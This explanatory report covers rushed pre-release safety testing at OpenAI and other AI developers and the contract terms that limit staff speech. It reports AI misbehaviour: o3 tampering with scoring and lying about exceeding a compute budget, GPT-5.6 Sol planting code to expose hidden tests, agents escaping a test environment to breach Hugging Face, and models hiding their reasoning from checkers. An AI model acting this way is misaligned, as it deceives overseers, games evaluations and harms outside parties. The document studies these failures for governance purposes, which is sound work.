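# Rushed safety testing and limits on staff speech at AI developers: the cases and the governance questions

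## What is tested before an AI model is released, and what are staff forbidden to say?

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities before releasing them to the public. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind check, for example, whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon or could break into a well-defended computer network on its own. The developers run many of these tests themselves, largely decide how long they last, and publish a summary of the results.

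Since 2024, employees and outside testers have said that developers cut safety testing short to meet release dates, including for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Over the same period, contract terms have exposed staff to penalties for saying so publicly. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

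### From training to release

A developer first fits the model to a huge body of text and other data, a stage called pre-training. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers and acts, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the desired behaviour. Engineers save copies of the model throughout training, called checkpoints.

Testing often starts before the final checkpoint exists, so the version that testers examine may differ from the one that customers get. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, compiles what developers and testers have published about the length of outside tests. An AI model did the initial research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so single entries should be treated with care. According to the list, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, had seven days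 with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Strictly, METR's findings from that week applied only to the earlier checkpoint.

A developer's own staff run its internal safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to such tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Every model within the policy's scope goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with a score that OpenAI chooses beforehand as a warning sign. "Deep dives" are much slower. Experts probe the model by hand, biologists run laboratory studies, or outside organisations make their own assessments. OpenAI uses deep dives to check the automated results, and its internal reviewers can ask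 for one when they want more evidence. OpenAI said it divided the tests this way because it was releasing better models more often and wanted tests that could keep up.

Even the automated tests need preparation. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, so testers use a variant that rarely refuses, give it the best available tools and try to draw out everything it can do. Specialists call this elicitation. It has no natural end, because a better prompt or tool may always reveal more, and OpenAI treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on the model's abilities. In a February account of its safety work, OpenAI (2025) said that its preparedness team measured dangerous capabilities, its safety and alignment researchers worked on the models' reliability, and its platform safety teams monitored for misuse after release.

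Employees start using a model before customers do, a stage that developers call internal deployment and that carries its own risks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers whether they had finished outside testing before this stage. In its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer said it had finished only some of its outside tests before broad internal use, and another said it had finished them afterwards. OpenAI tightened its process after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one.

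Outside testing usually happens in the last weeks before release. Third-party evaluators, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, are independent organisations that test a developer's models or examine its practices. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three kinds of help the company seeks: independent tests, reviews of its own methods, and trials in which subject experts try the model on tasks from their field. How much an evaluator can learn depends on its access to the model. Most have only black-box access, which means they can put questions to the model and read its answers. White-box access would let them inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it.

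Testing also depends on how much time evaluators have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says they still get "days rather than weeks". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. According to miclchen's list, METR's work on GPT-5 in 2025 took three weeks, while the UK institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

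The developer then compares the results with its safety framework, its written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out an approach in which developers fix risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if the safeguards are not in place. Developers' policies differ in detail, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a timetable for evaluations and conditions for halting development among the elements they share.

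OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical." A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while one with Critical capability opens a new kind of route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second report must show that the safeguards are good enough.

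OpenAI's model Astra is an example of this comparison. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August 2026 the company said it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, based on preliminary tests, and promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold, and it released the model two days later. Settling this question about a single kind of risk took roughly three weeks, even with the company's full attention. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was already rewriting its rules, so the 2025 text may not match current practice in every detail.

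OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises. The chief executive, or someone they designate, decides whether to release a model, and the board of directors can reverse the decision.

When developers release a model, they also publish a system card, which reports the model's safety tests and their results (Google calls its version a model card). Developers can revise the card after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a log of later changes. One of them, made 19 days after the release, corrected the scores on a health test that OpenAI had set up wrongly.

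### What the contracts forbid

A confidentiality agreement is a contract term that forbids a person to disclose a company's non-public information. OpenAI has published extracts from its agreements with outside testers. These agreements do not bind employees, but they indicate how broad such a term can be. Confidential information includes anything about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the tester learns through the work, as well as the terms of the agreement. It excludes what is already public, what the tester already knew, and what the tester properly learned from someone else. In one extract, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which it covers for as long as they remain secret.

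A non-disparagement clause forbids a person to criticise the company, even when the criticism uses only public information.

An employee who tells a reporter that the safety tests on a new model took five days may breach her confidentiality agreement if the company has not published that fact, however neutral her tone. A colleague who says only that the company is careless discloses nothing, so he may breach only a non-disparagement clause, if he signed one. Someone who says that the company is careless because the tests took five days risks breaching both. If the company later publishes the figure in a system card, anyone may repeat it, but people who signed a non-disparagement clause still may not call the company careless.

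Non-disparagement clauses often appear in separation agreements, the contracts that set the terms of an employee's departure and usually include a promise not to sue. Vested equity, the share in the company that an employee has already earned by working there, gives the employer leverage over someone who is leaving. Start-ups typically restrict the sale of such shares to control who owns them, as Business Insider explained in 2024. A former employee can therefore hold shares worth millions of dollars on paper and be unable to sell them without the company's cooperation. William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TIME in June 2024 that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement to keep the right to sell his shares. OpenAI's exit documents of that period forbade criticism for life, according to Vox reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward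 Former Employees*. Chief executive Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so.

The law can limit how employers use these terms. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish an employee for making. Retaliation is dismissal or any other penalty for raising a concern.

### Who can report how long a test took

This section covers testing and staff contracts together because outsiders seldom see how long a test took. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish the scope of its testing, the results and the reasons for a release, but not how long the testing took. Some system cards give dates for outside tests, but miclchen found many models whose outside tests had no published duration. The developer's own tests, which provide most of the evidence, are even harder for outsiders to date.

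Third-party evaluators fill only part of the gap. They sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish to ensure, in its words, "both confidentiality and factual accuracy". Under the extracts from these agreements, outputs from any model version that is not public at the time of publication are also confidential. Read literally, this covers an early checkpoint even after the finished model is on sale, so an evaluator who tested only that checkpoint would need OpenAI's permission to publish.

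The newest arrangements go further. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four evaluators access to checkpoints, source code, data and its researchers. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether models deceive their developers. It published its terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm.

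Staff are often the only source for when a checkpoint arrived, when the tests began and what remained undone on release day. At OpenAI, even employees outside the testing teams may request a summary of the results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. One person may have seen only part of the work, however, and readers usually cannot check an anonymous account. Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told TIME that broad confidentiality agreements made it risky to speak even apart from any ban on criticism. A reform that only removes a non-disparagement clause may therefore let former staff give their opinion without letting them share the evidence for it.

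### What confidentiality is for

AI developers have good reasons to keep secrets, including safety. The most familiar reason is commercial. Developers make costly choices about a model's design and training data that a rival could copy in weeks if it knew them, and a trade secret loses its legal protection once it is public. Even small technical details can reveal valuable information. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each word may be able to work out its size and architecture. They add that people who examine several developers' models can unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to another.

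Security is a stronger reason for secrecy. Developers protect dangerous models partly with classifiers, programs that detect and block harmful requests. Publishing how testers got past them would show attackers how to do the same. Publishing how a company guards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could help a thief steal them and run the model without safeguards.

Some test results are dangerous to publish. OpenAI's biological evaluations cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to releasing it, and include questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. A full record of the model's best answers would give readers instructions for making a weapon. In cybersecurity, a model like Astra can find flaws that a software's developers do not yet know about, and publishing those flaws before anyone has fixed them would expose everyone who uses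 the software. A well-meaning employee may not be able to tell which detail is harmful.

Another argument for confidentiality is that it protects trust within the company. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work needs a foundation of trust in which colleagues know "we will keep their confidences", and he called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". The worry is that product teams will show safety researchers less if they expect them to go to the press, and that the researchers will then catch fewer problems. TIME noted that the argument depends in part on the company's leaders behaving responsibly.

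These reasons justify secrecy about a great deal, but they apply poorly to the length of a test. Before release, a competitor might infer the launch date from the number of days of testing. After release, it is hard to see how an attacker or a rival could use that number, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen to publish such figures in their system cards. A confidentiality agreement broad enough to cover everything an employee learns at work applies equally to the five days of testing and the classifier's weak points.

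## Which releases were reportedly rushed through safety testing?

Most public allegations of shortened safety tests concern two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and o3 (April 2025). In both cases reporters relied mainly on anonymous sources, although OpenAI's replies and documents confirm part of what those sources said. In a separate failing, OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o only after the launch. In 2026 two OpenAI employees said the company was not monitoring its models properly while testing them, which is a different kind of complaint.

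### GPT-4o, May 2024

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush the testing of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date that the company's leaders had set. The article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, cites three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation.

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the original version of its Preparedness Framework, which the company had presented as a way to study catastrophic risks with scientific rigour. The framework provided for human evaluators, including trained biologists, and for outside auditors if the risks were high enough. OpenAI had also voluntarily pledged to the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously. But testers compressed GPT-4o's evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

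OpenAI invited staff to a launch party in San Francisco before the tests had begun. One of the three people complained to the Post that the company had planned it "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The early invitation shows that the leaders expected the launch to go ahead, but not that they would have ignored a bad result, since companies book parties in advance and the staff also expected GPT-4o to pass. Many employees were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new protocol as an afterthought.

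Most of OpenAI's account comes from a representative of its preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously. He confirmed that the evaluations took one week and conceded that the timing had been "squeezed", but said that a week was enough to complete them. He had anticipated the problem and spoken in April to company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

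To save time, the team also began dry runs a few weeks before the launch, so that every test would be ready to start when the model arrived. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews the results, that the group would have little time to analyse them.

The fallback plan is a good answer to the complaint about the party, because OpenAI could have kept its launch date by releasing the tested version if the new one failed. It answers the complaint about the week less well, since it would have helped only if the testers found the problem in time and the reviewers understood what it meant. The representative said the reviewers were short of time too.

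Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said that OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests, had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and had committed to allowing more time in future. The representative was blunter, saying that the team was rethinking its whole approach and had told itself not to repeat the experience.

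Both sides say that the tests took a week and that the process went badly. They disagree about whether a week was enough, and the Post's article doesn't include enough information to settle that. None of the three sources, as the Post quotes or paraphrases them, named a test that OpenAI skipped or a dangerous ability that the testers missed.

Two former employees criticised OpenAI under their own names, but neither described the GPT-4o tests. Jan Leike co-led the Superalignment team, which worked on the risks of AI far more advanced than today's. He resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, the former safety researcher who had signed a non-disparagement agreement, said on a podcast that he had noticed a pattern of rushed safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date". He had left in February, three months before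 GPT-4o came out, so his remark is evidence about earlier products. Both statements make the Post's story more plausible but don't confirm it.

Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher then at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, told the Post that the public had no meaningful assurance that companies followed their own safety policies. OpenAI, for example, had not yet published GPT-4o's system card when the article appeared, two months after the model's launch.

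### o3, April 2025

The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had slashed the time and resources it spent on safety tests. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and said staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate new models. The main example was o3, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released it later that month.

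The report compared those days with the six months that testers had with GPT-4, released in 2023. People who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper they discovered some of its concerning capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly (2025). A person who was testing o3 at the time called the change "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". Windows Central quotes another source as saying that OpenAI was not prioritising public safety at all.

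Testers had GPT-4 for six months but may have spent much less time working on it. Since then, OpenAI had automated many of its tests and had already tested o1 and o3-mini, two earlier models in the same family as the new one. A shorter test in 2025 could in principle have been as thorough as a longer one in 2023, but the sources said that testing had become less thorough as well as quicker.

Their two more specific complaints both appear in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. In one, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff said it was bad practice to test a checkpoint and then release a version that had changed since.

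The other complaint concerned fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of data. Someone who wanted to build a biological weapon might improve a model this way, so OpenAI had committed to trying it first, with custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that the company had done so only with older, less capable models. In the safety report for o3-mini, for instance, OpenAI mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a certain biological task after fine-tuning but gave no such result for its newer models.

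OpenAI replied that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the models it released, and that automated tests had made its work more efficient. It said that no common standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* that no law obliged developers to tell the public what their models could do, and that all of them were in a rush.

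### What OpenAI and METR published about o3

Some of these claims can be checked against the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), which covers o3 and a smaller model released with it. The card partly supports both sides on which checkpoints were tested. OpenAI ran automated tests throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then ran a final automated round on the launch candidates, the versions it was ready to release. Outside testers as a group received both early checkpoints and launch candidates, but at least one important outside evaluation, METR's, covered only earlier checkpoints.

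The complaint about fine-tuning still stands. It concerned how much more a model could do after training on specialist biological data. OpenAI wrote that it had given some versions of the models extra training, for example to produce a variant that does not refuse dangerous requests, but such a variant shows only what the model already knows.

OpenAI named five outside testers: METR, Apollo Research, the security company Pattern Labs, and the US and British government institutes. It gave a duration only for METR, whose work "spanned 15 days". That is longer than the "just days" the Financial Times reported, but both accounts can be true, since testers did not all have the same access.

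TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's published evaluation, in which METR said it had done the work "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected the models to score higher if testers put more effort into drawing out their abilities. On its website, METR called the evaluation preliminary.

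METR's statement is the best evidence that time to test o3 was short. METR spoke on the record about its own work, and it had some reason to be tactful because it relies on developers for access to their models. It did not say why the time was short or whether OpenAI's own staff were in the same position.

Even in that time, METR concluded that o3 was better at working on its own than any other public model, and better than earlier trends had led METR to expect. That weakens the argument that tests of o1 and o3-mini could replace longer testing of o3. METR also detected cheating in roughly 1% of o3's attempts. In one task, which was to make a computer program faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by replacing the function that measured the time.

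Apollo Research found another kind of deception. In one test, o3 had a budget of 100 computing credits and an instruction not to change it. The model raised the budget to 500 and, when an administrator asked about this later, falsely said it had stayed within the limit. Neither organisation thought the models were likely to cause a catastrophe, but METR said that testing a finished model gives only limited assurance.

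OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 did not reach the "High" threshold for any of the three risks it tracks. However, OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, a capability that would have counted as High. It also described all its results as lower bounds on capability. When a model is that close to a threshold, a small underestimate can change the decision, so a few more days of testing matter more than they would for a weaker model.

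Other models, including some from Anthropic, also had short outside tests. In the list that miclchen compiled, METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months before o3, in one week. The UK AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025. OpenAI did not clearly return to longer tests with its later models. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, had eight days with two versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Judged by length, o3 had more outside testing than some models that drew no comparable public complaint. The allegations may centre on OpenAI partly because it was OpenAI's staff and testers who spoke to reporters.

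### GPT-4o's late safety report

A developer can also release a model first and explain its safety tests later. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, almost three months after the model's launch. It includes a scorecard of the model's risks. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. Until the card was published, customers were using GPT-4o without being able to see the assessment that its release depended on.

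The delay is easy to establish, but it is weak evidence of how long anyone tested the model, because a developer may finish its tests on time and take weeks to write them up. OpenAI's representative said the team had completed the GPT-4o evaluations in the one week it had.

A late report is itself harmful because outside researchers cannot look for gaps in the tests until they know what the tests were, and by then the model may have millions of users.

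### Warnings inside OpenAI in 2026

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives in 2026 to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times journalists Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported this on 29 September, and their article also ran in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

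Unlike in the earlier cases, the reporters saw messages that the employees had written at the time. Hindsight cannot change an email written months before an accident, whereas a source who speaks afterward may remember a vague worry as a clear warning. Other parts of the story still depend on the employees' word, including the claim that OpenAI introduced no additional security protocols after the exchange. According to the full text in DT Next, the employees also said that colleagues had raised concerns for months, including about weaknesses in the software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and that the company had dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly.

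Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company was committed to safety, took reports seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development. In the comments The New York Times printed, he did not dispute the emails or explain the executives' answer. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

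The reporters presented the emails as part of a wider pattern, citing named sources. Researchers at Hacktron, a security company, said they had told OpenAI in July about a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, replied that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, said his team's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT languished until he contacted friends at the company. Both accounts concern OpenAI's response to outside warnings about ordinary computer security. They make it more plausible that the company also handled internal warnings badly, but they are not evidence about the model tests.

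### The attack on Hugging Face

The emails attracted attention because of what happened in July 2026, months after the employees sent them. OpenAI was testing the capabilities of a research-only model called Internal Model 1. An agent, a copy of the model that could act on its own, broke out of the test environment and gained access to OpenAI's systems and the internet. Sözcü's *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*, a Turkish newspaper report, describes what happened next, based on the review that OpenAI published on 26 August. The agent contacted other agents, one of which found 14 credentials that could give access to parts of Hugging Face and shared them with the rest. The agents then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on its servers, where they reached private data and more credentials.

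Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, said at the Black Hat security conference in August that the company's staff learned of the breakout only when Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which covered his talk, reported that this was the second time OpenAI's models had escaped and that this breakout was more sophisticated than the first. The agents used names such as "Jan18" for one another, and one asked another to hold off on an action until it received confirmation.

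The emails concerned monitoring, and OpenAI's monitoring failed, but the New York Times report does not prove that heeding the employees would have prevented the attack. It does not specify what measures they proposed, or whether those measures would have covered the environment from which the agents escaped. The emails may have concerned different tests altogether, since the executives were worried about a release date and Internal Model 1 was a research model. Closer monitoring might also have detected the breakout without stopping it, though even that would have let OpenAI act before its victim publicly disclosed the attack.

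The employees wanted OpenAI to monitor the models more closely during the tests; they did not complain that the tests were too short. As with GPT-4o and o3, they say they heard that the work had to fit the release date. But the risk arose earlier in this case. With GPT-4o and o3, staff feared what might happen once customers had the model, whereas at Hugging Face the test itself caused the harm. Running the same tests for longer, without closer monitoring, would have given the agents more time to escape.

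OpenAI lost control of a test, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. Anthropic said that three of its cases involved a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside company. Irregular told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it had resolved the issues and was developing standards for safe testing. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, because of its poor security and sloppy training, but that other companies were not much better. OpenAI has since paused some of its training and decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

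### Reports since October 2026

The latest complaints from staff are broader. In early October, a safety employee who had recently resigned from OpenAI said that a fast-paced culture made failures more likely and that the time for trial and error had passed (Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026). This criticism concerns the company as a whole and doesn't show how well OpenAI tested any particular model.

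In November, a much larger group of more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to the news site Axios (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the models said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

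OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It said it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

Mills's sources doubted that more time would be enough for testers to do their job, whereas the people who complained about GPT-4o and o3 assumed it would be. They said that researchers had found no technical way to control the most advanced models, and that some of these models hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it to the people checking them. If that is right, extra weeks would help less than they would have in 2024. The claim is hard to assess from outside because the public cannot use these models and the sources are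 anonymous.

Some outside evaluators are getting much more time. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, under which Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. By comparison, METR had 15 days with o3. The comparison is inexact because the new assessments begin with models in training and internal use, rather than serving as a final check before release. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give them the same access as employees.

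### The cases by type of evidence

The table separates what people alleged from what documents or the companies themselves confirm.

| Case | Complaint | Who made it | What supports it | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI squeezed the tests into one week | Three anonymous people, in the Washington Post | A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed the week | The week was enough, and future tests would get more time |
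| o3, April 2025 | Testers had only days, and some tested earlier checkpoints | Eight people, in the Financial Times | The system card confirms that METR tested earlier checkpoints; METR said on the record that its time was "relatively short" | Speed and thoroughness were in balance, and the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final model |
| GPT-4o's system card, August 2024 | The safety report came almost three months after the launch | Anyone can compare the dates | The date on the card, which does not show how long the tests took | OpenAI said that it had run extensive internal and external tests |
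| OpenAI's tests in 2026 | Too little monitoring during tests | Two employees, in the New York Times | Emails that the reporters saw | OpenAI takes concerns seriously but needs to move faster on security |
| Unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models, November 2026 | The companies cannot control the models well enough to release them | More than two dozen anonymous sources, in Mills | No published test results | OpenAI has new safety requirements; Anthropic may slow down or hold back |

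## What does a shorter test miss?

Whether a week is enough to test a model like GPT-4o depends on the kind of test. Computers can repeat some tests thousands of times overnight. Other tests need people to write new software, recruit participants or read through what the model did.

### What testers do with extra time

Much of the testing time goes into elicitation, the search for better prompts and tools. METR's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max illustrates how much the tools can matter. METR estimated the model's "time horizon", the length of software task at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's usual scaffold and under an hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. A tester who had tried only the Codex scaffold would have reported a horizon less than half as long. The gap is approximate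 because METR could not finish a like-for-like comparison during the assessment.

Building a new test usually takes longer than running an old one. Apollo Research received a checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's launch in February 2026, and a second checkpoint two days later. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected the experiments it had in mind to take a long time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment.

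Fine-tuning can reveal risks that prompting cannot, because training can give a model knowledge it lacked. Before releasing gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as possible to see whether a malicious user could bring it to High capability in biology or cybersecurity. Few organisations outside the largest developers have the equipment to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outside groups to review its methods and results instead. The review alone took several weeks, and OpenAI changed the final procedure because of it.

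Studies with people are the hardest to hurry, because organisers have to find participants and wait while they work, and more computers don't speed up either step. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model. For GPT-5, it asked a panel of specialists to invent biological scenarios and work through them with a version of the model that answers any request. The specialists then scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice, so the novice scores were experts' estimates. To measure the effect directly, researchers run an uplift trial, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists uplift trials among the evidence behind the release.

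Testers also need time to read transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, because a score can be wrong if the model cheated. METR used an automated monitor to search 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs. The monitor flagged 27, and staff who read them decided that 14 involved real cheating. Counting those 14 as failures cut the model's time horizon by about an hour.

Cheating was a much bigger problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June. In some tasks, the model planted code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. METR calculated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

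Even careful checks can miss problems the first time. Twelve days after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered one benchmark score because an improved detector found three instances of cheating that the original had missed. In March it reported 14 more unintended solutions on another benchmark. Each correction changed a score by less than a quarter of a percentage point, and the benchmarks measured general ability rather than danger.

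Finally, testers should repeat their work on the checkpoint that customers will get. METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max began on 4 November with an early checkpoint. OpenAI supplied another on 7 November and confirmed on 11 November that it was the final one. The next day, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected this checkpoint's results and said that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report only two days later, on 14 November. Apart from results labelled as coming from an early checkpoint, METR collected everything in its published report after the warning.

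### How long outside testers had

Most durations in the table come from miclchen's list. The entries for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol draw on METR's own accounts. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.

| Model | Outside tester | Published time | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint only |
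| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work | None listed |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) | Earlier checkpoints and simple scaffolds |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Microsoft's AI Red Team | Several weeks | Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" |
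| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Late bug notice; unfinished comparison of scaffolds |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | None listed |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least two to three days of attacks on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | None listed |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | None listed |
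| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Too much cheating for a robust measurement |

Apart from Microsoft's "several weeks", none of the stated times reaches the 20 business days in the European code of practice. The figures are approximate, as the two for o3 show, and they cover only tests whose length someone published. An evaluator who gets access a week before launch may also spend less than a week testing.

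Some outside review now continues after release. Five days after launching Opus 4.6, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the work people gave it. METR (2026) published its review of that report in March, about five weeks after the launch. A review after launch can still lead a developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR spent a month assessing the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, rather than one model just before its launch.

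### How many runs reveal a rare failure?

Some failures occur only occasionally, so the chance of seeing one depends on how many times testers run the model. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in a share *p* of its runs. The chance that a single run is clean is 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers therefore see at least one failure with probability

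1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs, a team that completes 60 runs a day has a 26% chance of seeing it in five days (300 runs) and a 95% chance in fifty days (3,000 runs). If customers of a popular product gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it would fail about a thousand times daily.

A clean result also doesn't rule out rare failures. After 300 runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

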